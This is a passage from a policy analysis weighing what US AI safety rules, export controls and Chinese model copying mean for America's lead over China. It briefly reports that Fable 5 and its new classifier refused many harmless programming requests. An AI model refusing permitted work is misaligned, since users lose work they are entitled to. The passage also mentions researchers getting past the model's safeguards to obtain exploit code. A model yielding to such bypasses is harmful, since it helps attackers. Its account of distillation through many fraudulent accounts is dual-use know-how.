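The last two rows reflect Alexander's concessions that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten rules of that size together might decide a close race. Ten such rules would multiply training costs by about 2.6, and the delay could then exceed the whole lead.

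His figure of one to two years for T looks about right. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, which means tenfold growth in 17 to 20 months. But Chinese models trail by only four to seven months, a much shorter lag than Alexander's tenfold advantage should produce.

One explanation is that compute matters less than he thought, so losing 2 percent of it would delay American developers by only a day or two. The other is that Chinese developers make up for their lack of compute by copying American models and methods. In that case, losing 2 percent would delay American developers by about five days, which is 4 percent of a four-month lead. Losing 10 percent would delay them by more than three weeks, or about a fifth of the lead. Anyone worried about the lead should plan for the copying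 explanation, but even then the direct delay from testing is small.

The delay also doesn't grow over time. A company that always pays 2 percent more for training stays about five days behind where it would have been.

### How large the training budget is

Alexander's percentages are low partly because he assumes an enormous training budget. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and will cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Alexander's $25 million of testing would be 5 percent of a $500 million programme, with a delay of 11 to 13 days.

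That comparison is too harsh, because a company could have spent the testing money on any part of its research, not just on training one model. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. For a company at that threshold, $25 million a year is 0.75 percent of the budget. Multiplying by ten for complexity and delay, as Alexander's contacts suggested, gives 7.5 percent, or 16 to 19 days.

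Most published estimates are lower. Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the $191 million spent training Google's Gemini. The Center for AI Policy, where Wilson worked, gave an upper estimate of 0.5 percent of training costs in *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, under the strictest duties European legislators were then considering. Both organisations were arguing for binding rules, so they had a reason to find the costs low.

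At the other end, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act adds as much as 17 percent, and up to €400,000 per system, to the development costs of affected systems. If both figures describe the same system, it cost about €2.4 million to build, roughly one two-hundredth of the cost of a frontier model. An extra €400,000 is a heavy expense for a small company but hardly matters to OpenAI.

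Wilson's $235,000 looks out of date. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Yet even 5,000 hours at $200 an hour would cost $1 million, or 0.2% of a $500 million programme.

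### Costs that don't appear on the bill

Rohit Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that this kind of arithmetic misses most of the cost, because a company can't separate safety testing from the rest of its work. Researchers have to coordinate with the testers, wait for them and answer their questions, so everyone tries out new ideas more slowly. He gives the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. He says the strain that department puts on the business is far greater than its 2.5 percent share of the staff. He also doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire are seeking more compliance work.

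Official cost estimates could easily miss delays. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes how California estimated the cost of the risk assessments that its privacy rules require. The state averaged the hourly wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40, worked out a cost per business, and multiplied it by the number of businesses, for a first-year total of $89 million to $354 million. This method measures the cost of paperwork and would not count the cost of shipping a product a month late.

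The friction Krishnan describes matters more than its size suggests because a slower pace, unlike a higher bill, puts a developer further behind every year. If friction cut a developer's pace by 2.5 percent, the same share as Facebook's lawyers, it would lose nine days a year. At 10 percent, it would lose five weeks a year and use up a four-month lead in a little over three years. Friction would have to slow research by a third to eliminate that lead within a year.

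He does not measure the strain at Facebook, and he accepts that the company presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to justify it. His point about hiring is weaker. A reader who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want to build powerful AI with some care and that many have moved to Anthropic, though the reader admits that these researchers may not be typical. A uniform rule would also apply to every large American developer, so a researcher who disliked the paperwork could not escape it by switching between them, though some could go abroad or to a small start-up.

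The objection is most convincing for rules that reach far beyond AI companies. Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as Alexander describes it, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess it for discrimination every year and offer appeals. He thinks such a law could do real damage, because China hopes to win by applying AI widely and small organisations may decide that using AI isn't worth the trouble. California's SB 53, by contrast, binds only about five to eight companies, according to Brookings.

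### What the state laws have cost so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the evidence on how much time companies spend complying with it is mostly indirect. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill and so isn't neutral, says the law formalises transparency practices that responsible developers already follow voluntarily. The law's design supports that claim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. A company that already publishes a safety policy therefore has little new to do.

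According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three state laws share nearly identical definitions and requirements. They have not become the expensive patchwork that supporters of a moratorium predicted, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that if the federal government adopts substantially equivalent standards, a developer can meet certain state duties by complying with those. Even AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

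The legal risk is harder to estimate. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its latest model, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The complaint came after the release, so it didn't delay the model. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen, and a company that just meets the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day. But if every launch brings a dispute, senior staff will spend time preparing for it, which is the sort of burden Krishnan has in mind.

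Outside evaluation would probably cost companies more than disclosure. Legislators added a requirement for it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and New York dropped it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Alexander estimates the cost of audits and chip tracking together at perhaps 1 percent of training costs. Opponents presumably expected outside evaluation to cost more, or feared what it would lead to. The first real evidence will come from Illinois, where audits begin in 2028.

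### Holding back a finished model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for Mythos and gave access to only a handful of organisations, though no law required it to. It released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nothing stopped Anthropic from using Mythos in its own research while customers waited.

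The wait still took staff away from building the next model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against hacking, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A law requiring better safeguards would divert staff in the same way, but only at companies that would otherwise have done less.

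The voluntary 30-day review could overlap almost completely with work of this kind. CSIS notes that CAISI already has agreements to test models before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Without any overlap, the review would shorten the lead in released models by one month. The company would lose a month of sales once, and then sell each model against rivals that had had an extra month to improve. Chinese developers must also pass a review before they can launch a public service in China.

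In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standards after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. It had planned to release the model in October. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the October release, OpenAI's decision delayed its best public model by about as long as a 30-day review would have.

A law that imposed the same standard on every developer would not have delayed OpenAI any further that autumn. A rule slows companies only by the delay it adds to what they would accept anyway, and in 2026 they accepted quite a lot. But under SB 53, developers can be penalized for breaking their own published commitments, so the law may have influenced what looks like a voluntary choice.

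### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The longest delay the American government is known to have forced on a frontier model in 2026 came from export controls, not a safety law. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted security partners. An export-control order on 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw both.

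The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic, the company subject to the order, is right, Washington withdrew an American model over something a Chinese model could also do.

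Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The withdrawal reduced the lead in released models only temporarily. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, including Opus 4.8, which Z.ai itself rated slightly above its new GLM-5.2 at coding. The effect on development is less clear. The order barred Anthropic's non-citizen employees from using the two models, as Fortune (2026) reported on 13 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser say up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Some of those employees have become citizens, and the rest could still use Opus 4.8, so Anthropic must have lost much less than 18 days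 of research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the launch of an improved version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, only two months after Fable 5 came back.

The new classifier also made the product worse. It blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 already refused many of these because Anthropic had set its safeguards cautiously. Axios reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions with the September release, so part of this problem may have lasted about two months.

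The larger risk was that the order had no stated standard and no end date. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses. One measure is how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's account is right, the government would have had little reason to act in June under a law that used this measure.

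Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had initially limited that model's release at the government's request. American developers therefore already face delays that no statute specifies, and a statute with a fixed timetable might shorten them.

### Customers who turned to Chinese models

A delayed release can slow development if the company loses customers and their revenue. Customers' use of Chinese models surged in June. On OpenRouter, they used 25 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) on Chinese models in the last week of the month, more than double the figure at the end of May and 78 percent more than on American models, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The article attributes the surge partly to fear that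 Washington might cut off other services.

Price explains more of the shift to Chinese models than the order does. Nikkei Asia reports that the Chinese models GLM and Kimi cost about one-twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that moving much of its work to them, along with other steps, had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models of the previous week were all Chinese, and the order came only at the end of that week. GLM-5.2 also appeared in mid-June and would have attracted customers without the order.

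Company spending has changed more gradually. The share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering open-weight models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Fortune (2026) reported in August. Those platforms also offer American models, so the rise overstates the move to Chinese ones.

If the withdrawal cost Anthropic 2.5 percent of a year's research budget, half of what it would lose if all its income stopped for 18 days, the earlier formula implies a setback of about six days. A lasting loss of customers would cost more. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that cheap open models could force American companies to cut prices until they invested too little, which might also lead them to neglect safety. That pressure would exist without any American rule, but a long review would add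 to it.

### What a slowdown would cost

Rules that deliberately slow research cost far more than any of these. Their effect on the lead depends on how much of China's progress relies on American developers. If Chinese developers make part of their progress by copying American models, they slow down when the Americans do. A simple formula captures this:

remaining lead = L − s(1 − d).

L is the American lead in months, s is the number of months of progress American developers lose, and d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on the leader. If d is 0, Chinese developers continue at full speed, and if d is 0.5, they lose half a month for every month the Americans lose. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts. A negative number means Chinese developers are ahead.

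| Progress lost (s) | L = 3, d = 0 | L = 3, d = 0.5 | L = 7, d = 0 | L = 7, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 6 months | −3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 months | −9 | −3 | −5 | 1 |

With a seven-month lead, the United States could lose six months of progress and stay ahead even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. With a three-month lead, the same loss would leave it level with China at best. The United States could lose 12 months and stay ahead only if its lead is long and Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones.

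The time lost, s, is usually shorter than the delay a rule requires, because research rarely stops completely. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to set companies back about two months. If d is 0, that would reduce a three-month lead to one month, or a seven-month lead to five.

The columns where d is 0.5 probably understate how much of the American lead a short slowdown would lose. A developer seven months behind still has seven months of released American progress to copy, so a one-month American pause would hardly affect it at first. It would run short of things to copy only as it caught up. China's dependence on the leader therefore does more to stop it from pulling far ahead than to protect the first few months of the American lead.

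The formula also treats every month of progress as equal, although a month lost just before AI speeds up its own development would matter far more than a month lost now. The timing of a slowdown is therefore as important as its length, which is the strongest reason to doubt the reassuring numbers for a seven-month lead. How quickly Chinese developers could advance without American models to copy depends on their own chips and skills.

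## Whether Chinese developers have the chips and the know-how to take the lead

If American developers stopped work for much longer than their lead, Chinese developers would probably overtake them, but would then progress more slowly than they do now. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals, and they get access to some of the best ones through smuggling or by renting data centres abroad. They also learn from American models, though nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on this.

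### What Washington allows and what Beijing accepts

The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running models. In January 2026 Washington began reviewing applications case by case. The chips are routed through the United States so the government can collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The arrangement doesn't cover Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia chips.

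Beijing let in few of the chips that Washington had approved. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s only in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. According to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but their government was reluctant to rely more on American technology.

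Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia sold most of the Hong Kong stockpile in other quarters, it had not yet counted those chips as sales, or the figure of 600,000 is too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

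The stockpile would matter a great deal if Chinese developers could use it. A cluster of 100,000 H200s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold for a frontier model, in about a month, and a cluster of 600,000 could do it in five days. Beijing has done more than Washington to keep Chinese developers from using the H200.

### What Chinese factories can make

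American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, which is about three-quarters of the H200's and a third of the B200's.

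China's larger problem is how much computing power it can produce. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei at about 1 to 2 percent of American output in 2026. Its estimate is lower partly because American output also includes chips designed by Google and Amazon. If Nvidia accounts for 60 percent of American output, 4 percent of Nvidia's production is 2.4 percent of the American total. The drop from 4 to 2 percent in 2027 reflects Nvidia's output growing much faster than Huawei's.

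Chinese chipmakers can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. They also struggle to make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip. Anthropic and the Institute for Progress both favour export controls, so they have a reason to stress how well the controls work. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, but this doesn't contradict either organisation, since Huawei can lead a market that gets few Nvidia chips and still produce far too few of its own.

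### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Chinese developers make up part of the shortage with smuggled chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced American chips to China. That alleged scheme is worth about as much as a quarter of Nvidia's licensed sales there. Anthropic cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. On 3 December Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

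Renting chips abroad avoids the need to smuggle them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Until November, export law covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips.

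The Commerce Department closed much of this path with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said it had designed the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies with headquarters in China with more than 12 million TPP. Facilities that share work over a network count together.
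- Data centres already above that level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, a data centre of that size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could still rent many small, unconnected sites to run finished models or do small experiments, but not to train a frontier model. Enforcement is harder to predict, because the rule depends on what a seller knows about its customers' customers. The same rule abolished an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

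### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon write tighter limits into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that Scott had not signalled support for them before. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

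| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; cover remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls |

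None of this was law by 4 December. If the bill passes this month, the Blackwell ban will run until at least mid-2028. Chip tracking could take much longer to start, because the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require it, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones. A smuggler who knows the inspection date can return the chips for the day. Under the March text, tracking might not begin until December 2027, and Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to automate AI research that year.

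Nvidia said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors, without waiting for the deadline. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains since Congress began adding them to the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Chip policy compared with safety rules

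The Institute for Progress has projected how much more compute the United States would add in 2026 than China. The formula used earlier to convert the cost of safety rules into a delay can also convert these projections into one, again assuming that American developers take 17 to 20 months to increase their training compute tenfold.

| Change | American compute advantage | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
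| Open sales of better chips | From 10-fold to 2-fold | 12–14 months |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | From 31-fold to 10-fold | 8–10 months |
| Safety rules that add 10% to training costs | From 10-fold to 9.1-fold | About 3 weeks |
| Safety rules that add 2% | From 10-fold to 9.8-fold | About 5 days |

The short Chinese lag suggests that compute matters less than the formula assumes, in which case the delays in months are too long. But correcting for this would shrink every row by the same proportion, so open chip sales would still shorten the lead by about 80 times as much as a rule that adds 2 percent to training costs, and smuggling by almost 60 times as much.

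The projection for open sales has not come true, because Beijing turned most of the chips away. The table also leaves out the friction that Krishnan describes, which could make a rule cost far more than its budget. And the comparison does not rebut the case for tight chip controls without safety rules, since Congress can control chips whatever it does about safety. Still, it shows that a legislator could accept most disclosure and testing rules and more than make up for the loss by reducing smuggling slightly. Reducing it enough to raise the American advantage from 10-fold to 10.2-fold would offset a 2 percent rule.

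### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May paper goes further than a trade of this kind, arguing that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting at once on both chips and distillation. The paper expects transformative AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028, and describes two scenarios for that year.

In the first scenario, policymakers have stopped most smuggling, closed off overseas data centres, restricted chip-making equipment and disrupted Chinese copying of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American developer makes a leap as large as Mythos Preview, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate on safety.

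In the second scenario, policymakers do nothing more or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing spreads AI through its economy and armed forces faster than Washington does. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and "good enough" models across the developing world. Chinese developers can export older chips because they use American ones at home.

Anthropic introduces the second scenario by warning that Chinese companies could end up "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they stay a few months behind. Evaluators measure roughly the same gap now, so the scenario mostly continues the present. In Anthropic's account, Chinese developers with continued access to American chips and models would remain followers as long as American developers kept advancing.

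The forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes that compute matters more than anything else and that talent and clever methods can't replace it. It also assumes that enforcement works, that Chinese factories stay years behind, and that American companies detect most of the copying. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at the range, but the compute figures give a similar one. It cites a study that estimates an elevenfold American advantage in compute if Washington tightens its controls. At the usual rate of growth, American developers would take 18 to 21 months to increase their compute elevenfold.

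That calculation assumes that a single developer controls all of each country's compute. If five American companies each had a fifth of the American total, each would have only 2.2 times as much as all of China. A Chinese state project that pooled the country's chips would then be about six months behind each of them. Beijing has made no concerted move to do this, but it could, and an American lead of two years would give it a strong reason to.

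Anthropic wrote in the paper that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open releases, but this already looks doubtful because Moonshot has since published the weights of its two strongest models.

Anthropic would gain commercially if Washington took its advice. Chinese models compete with its products at a small fraction of the price, and Anthropic says Chinese developers copy those products. The cost of the chip controls would fall mainly on Nvidia and the equipment makers. But the paper's goal also fits Amodei's request in September that developers slow down for safety work, because a longer lead would leave more time for that work.

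### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Huang has made the opposite case for years. In an April podcast interview he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He argues that if Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, they will buy Huawei's, funding the research that makes it a serious rival. Huang has an obvious interest, and Nvidia lobbied last year to strip a similar measure from the defence bill. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who don't sell chips, also think the controls backfired.

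Anthropic replies that Beijing began subsidising chipmaking before the controls existed, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national investment fund, and that the fund's money has not solved the hardest manufacturing problems. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency.

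The H200 episode mostly supports Anthropic's position. Washington offered the chips and Beijing left them in a warehouse, so American sales would not have made China much more dependent on American chips. Beijing seems to want its own chip industry whatever Washington does. The episode also weakens the claim that export controls are what hold Chinese developers back, since Beijing was willing to go without 600,000 powerful chips.

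China's access to chipmaking equipment is a better test of export controls than its access to chips. If China can buy the machines, banning chips protects Huawei from competition and does little to stop it from expanding. China is still buying many of them, and will account for about 20 percent of revenue this year at ASML, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines. The MATCH Act addresses this weakness, although negotiators softened it so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

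Much of the disagreement is about timing. Export controls reduce Chinese compute now but may increase it in the 2030s. People who expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two should care mostly about the immediate effect, while those who think AI will spread slowly, as Graylin does, have good reason to worry about a strong Chinese chip industry ten years from now.

### How distillation works

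A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a developer can see all of a stronger model's probabilities, it can train its own model to reproduce them by minimising

−Σ p(x) log q(x).

Here p(x) is the probability the stronger model gives to token x, q(x) is the probability the weaker model gives it, and the sum is over all possible tokens. The weaker model learns more this way than from correct answers alone, because the probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

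American companies mostly sell their models' text without the token probabilities, so a rival has to work from finished answers. It writes a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model through many accounts, throws out the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model on the rest. In the formula, p is then 1 for the token the stronger model wrote and 0 for every other token. A rival can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work.

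The method is cheap. At $25 per million tokens, a developer would pay $125,000 to collect a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, whereas training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the developer spread the questions over 1,000 accounts, each account would send only 1,000 questions and might look like an ordinary business customer.

However, a developer needs a capable model of its own, which takes compute, before it can learn much from another model's answers. It also can't copy a model it can't use, so when Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, it kept most distillers from copying the model. A rule that holds back every finished model for a month would likewise delay copying by Chinese developers.

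### What American developers allege

Anthropic alleges in its paper that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade its rules on who may use its models, then systematically collect the answers. It says they also use American models as tools in their own research. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned the copying. The White House science office has issued a memo on it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

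Some of the evidence comes from China. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid building their own sources of training data, and an article in a state-owned outlet that called copying the "back door" their business model depends on. This makes it hard to doubt that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't show how much of Chinese progress depends on it. The companies making the accusation also have a commercial interest, since they lose sales to the models they say are copies. Anthropic calls the practice illicit but also asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal, so current law may not clearly forbid it.

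Sheehan links distillation to scarce compute. A developer with plenty of chips can generate its own training data and run thousands of experiments, while a developer without them can save much of that effort by copying. If this is right, tighter chip controls would give Chinese developers more reason to distil. Anthropic expects the controls to weaken distillation, because developers still need a minimum amount of compute to do it well. Both effects could occur, and nobody has measured which is larger.

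Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, has testified that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. The results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support this. The export-control order had limited sales of Fable 5 to 18 days in total before K3's release, leaving little time to distill from it. K3 still beat Fable 5 on about a third of the tests Moonshot published, and it beat Opus 4.8 on most of them. A model trained mainly to imitate others would not normally beat them so often. However, Moonshot chose the tests, and K3 did much worse in the British and American governments' hacking assessment, so this is moderate evidence at best.

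Chinese developers also learn from work that anyone can read. DeepSeek's quick follow-up to OpenAI's first reasoning model suggests that knowing an approach works can help a lot even without the details, and no law against fraudulent accounts can prevent that. Chinese developers publish many of their own models, so each can build on the others' work without American help.

Anthropic has reason to stress copying, yet it calls Chinese researchers "world-class" and cites their ability as one reason their models are close to American ones. It argues that they lack compute, and that finding better methods takes many experiments. If so, Chinese progress would be slower without American help, but it would not stop.

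### What would happen if American developers slowed

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of d, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American developers. If American developers were six months ahead in May 2026, and the measures in the paper would extend that lead to between 12 and 24 months within two years, Chinese developers would be progressing at 25 to 75 percent of the American pace over that period. By this account, American chips and models together provide 25 to 75 percent of Chinese progress.

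An American slowdown would remove only part of that, because smugglers would still deliver chips and Chinese developers could still use every American model already on sale. If chips and copying contribute equally, d is between about 0.13 and 0.38. Published American research, which Anthropic's measures would not stop, might push it higher. But Anthropic is arguing that Chinese developers are dependent, so its numbers may be too high. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable, so the 0.5 in the earlier table is close to the most favourable case for a slowdown. If American developers started six months ahead and lost six months of progress, they would still be between about half a month and three months ahead.

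Chinese developers would probably keep improving if American developers slowed down. They would start with a backlog of American models to copy, and their supply of chips would keep growing, though slowly. If the slowdown were shorter than the American lead, Chinese developers would probably stay behind but close much of the gap.

Chinese developers would probably overtake American developers if the Americans stopped completely for longer than it took to catch up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halt research for a year. Chinese developers might need about six months to draw level, since they would have plenty to copy. After that they would have to find the next steps themselves, at perhaps 50 to 90 percent of their present pace, and would end the year three to five months ahead. They might gain less, because they would be exploring with about a tenth of the American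 compute. Unless AI had begun to speed up its own development in the meantime, the Americans could probably then catch up again, because they would have more chips and could study open-weight Chinese models.

The leading developers have never stopped, so any prediction of what would happen if they did is uncertain. The nearest precedent is the year after GPT-4's release, when American models improved only modestly. Chinese developers still needed 14 months to pass GPT-4, which suggests that followers don't catch up automatically. But they had far less money and experience then than they do now.

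Better evidence may arrive in 2027. If Washington enforces the remote-access rule and Congress passes the chip bills, Chinese developers will lose much of their foreign compute while American models stay on sale. If the Chinese lag then grows well beyond seven months, chips mattered more than copying in keeping Chinese developers close, and an American slowdown would shrink the American lead by more than a d of 0.5 implies. If the lag hardly changes, Chinese developers depend less on foreign chips than Anthropic believes, but it would still be unclear whether copying or their own research had kept them close.

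## What China requires of its own developers

China has had binding national rules on AI since 2022, and companies must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. Almost all of these requirements concern what a model tells people, especially about politics. They do little to stop a model from helping with weapons or hacking, or from escaping its developer's control, and they place few limits on research into future models.

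### The rules so far

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote most of the rules, some of them jointly with other ministries. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace the first two to a fear of losing control over information. Recommendation algorithms could push personalised stories ahead of the official news, and deepfakes could spread convincing fabrications. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The main ones are:

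| Rule | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Issued 2021, in force March 2022 | Register algorithms; let users turn off personalisation |
| Synthetic media | Issued 2022, in force January 2023 | Label AI-generated content; register users under their real names |
| Generative AI | Issued July 2023, in force August 2023 | Assess, test and file a service before public launch |
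| Content labelling | Issued March 2025, in force September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Ethics review | Issued March 2026 | Set up ethics committees; send some high-risk work to outside experts |
| Human-like chatbots | Issued April 2026, in force July 2026 | Assess safety before launch and again as the service grows |

Many provisions of the first two rules were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". Their lasting results were the register of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI, and officials' experience of dealing with companies. The labelling duty also developed gradually. It first appeared in 2021, when regulators hardly enforced it, and became precise only in 2025, as Sheehan recounts in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*.

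The first draft of the generative AI rule was much stricter than the final version. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a language model could do. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied against the draft. The final text, issued in July, adopted many of their suggestions. TC260, a standards committee tied to the CAC, then worked out the details in technical standards.

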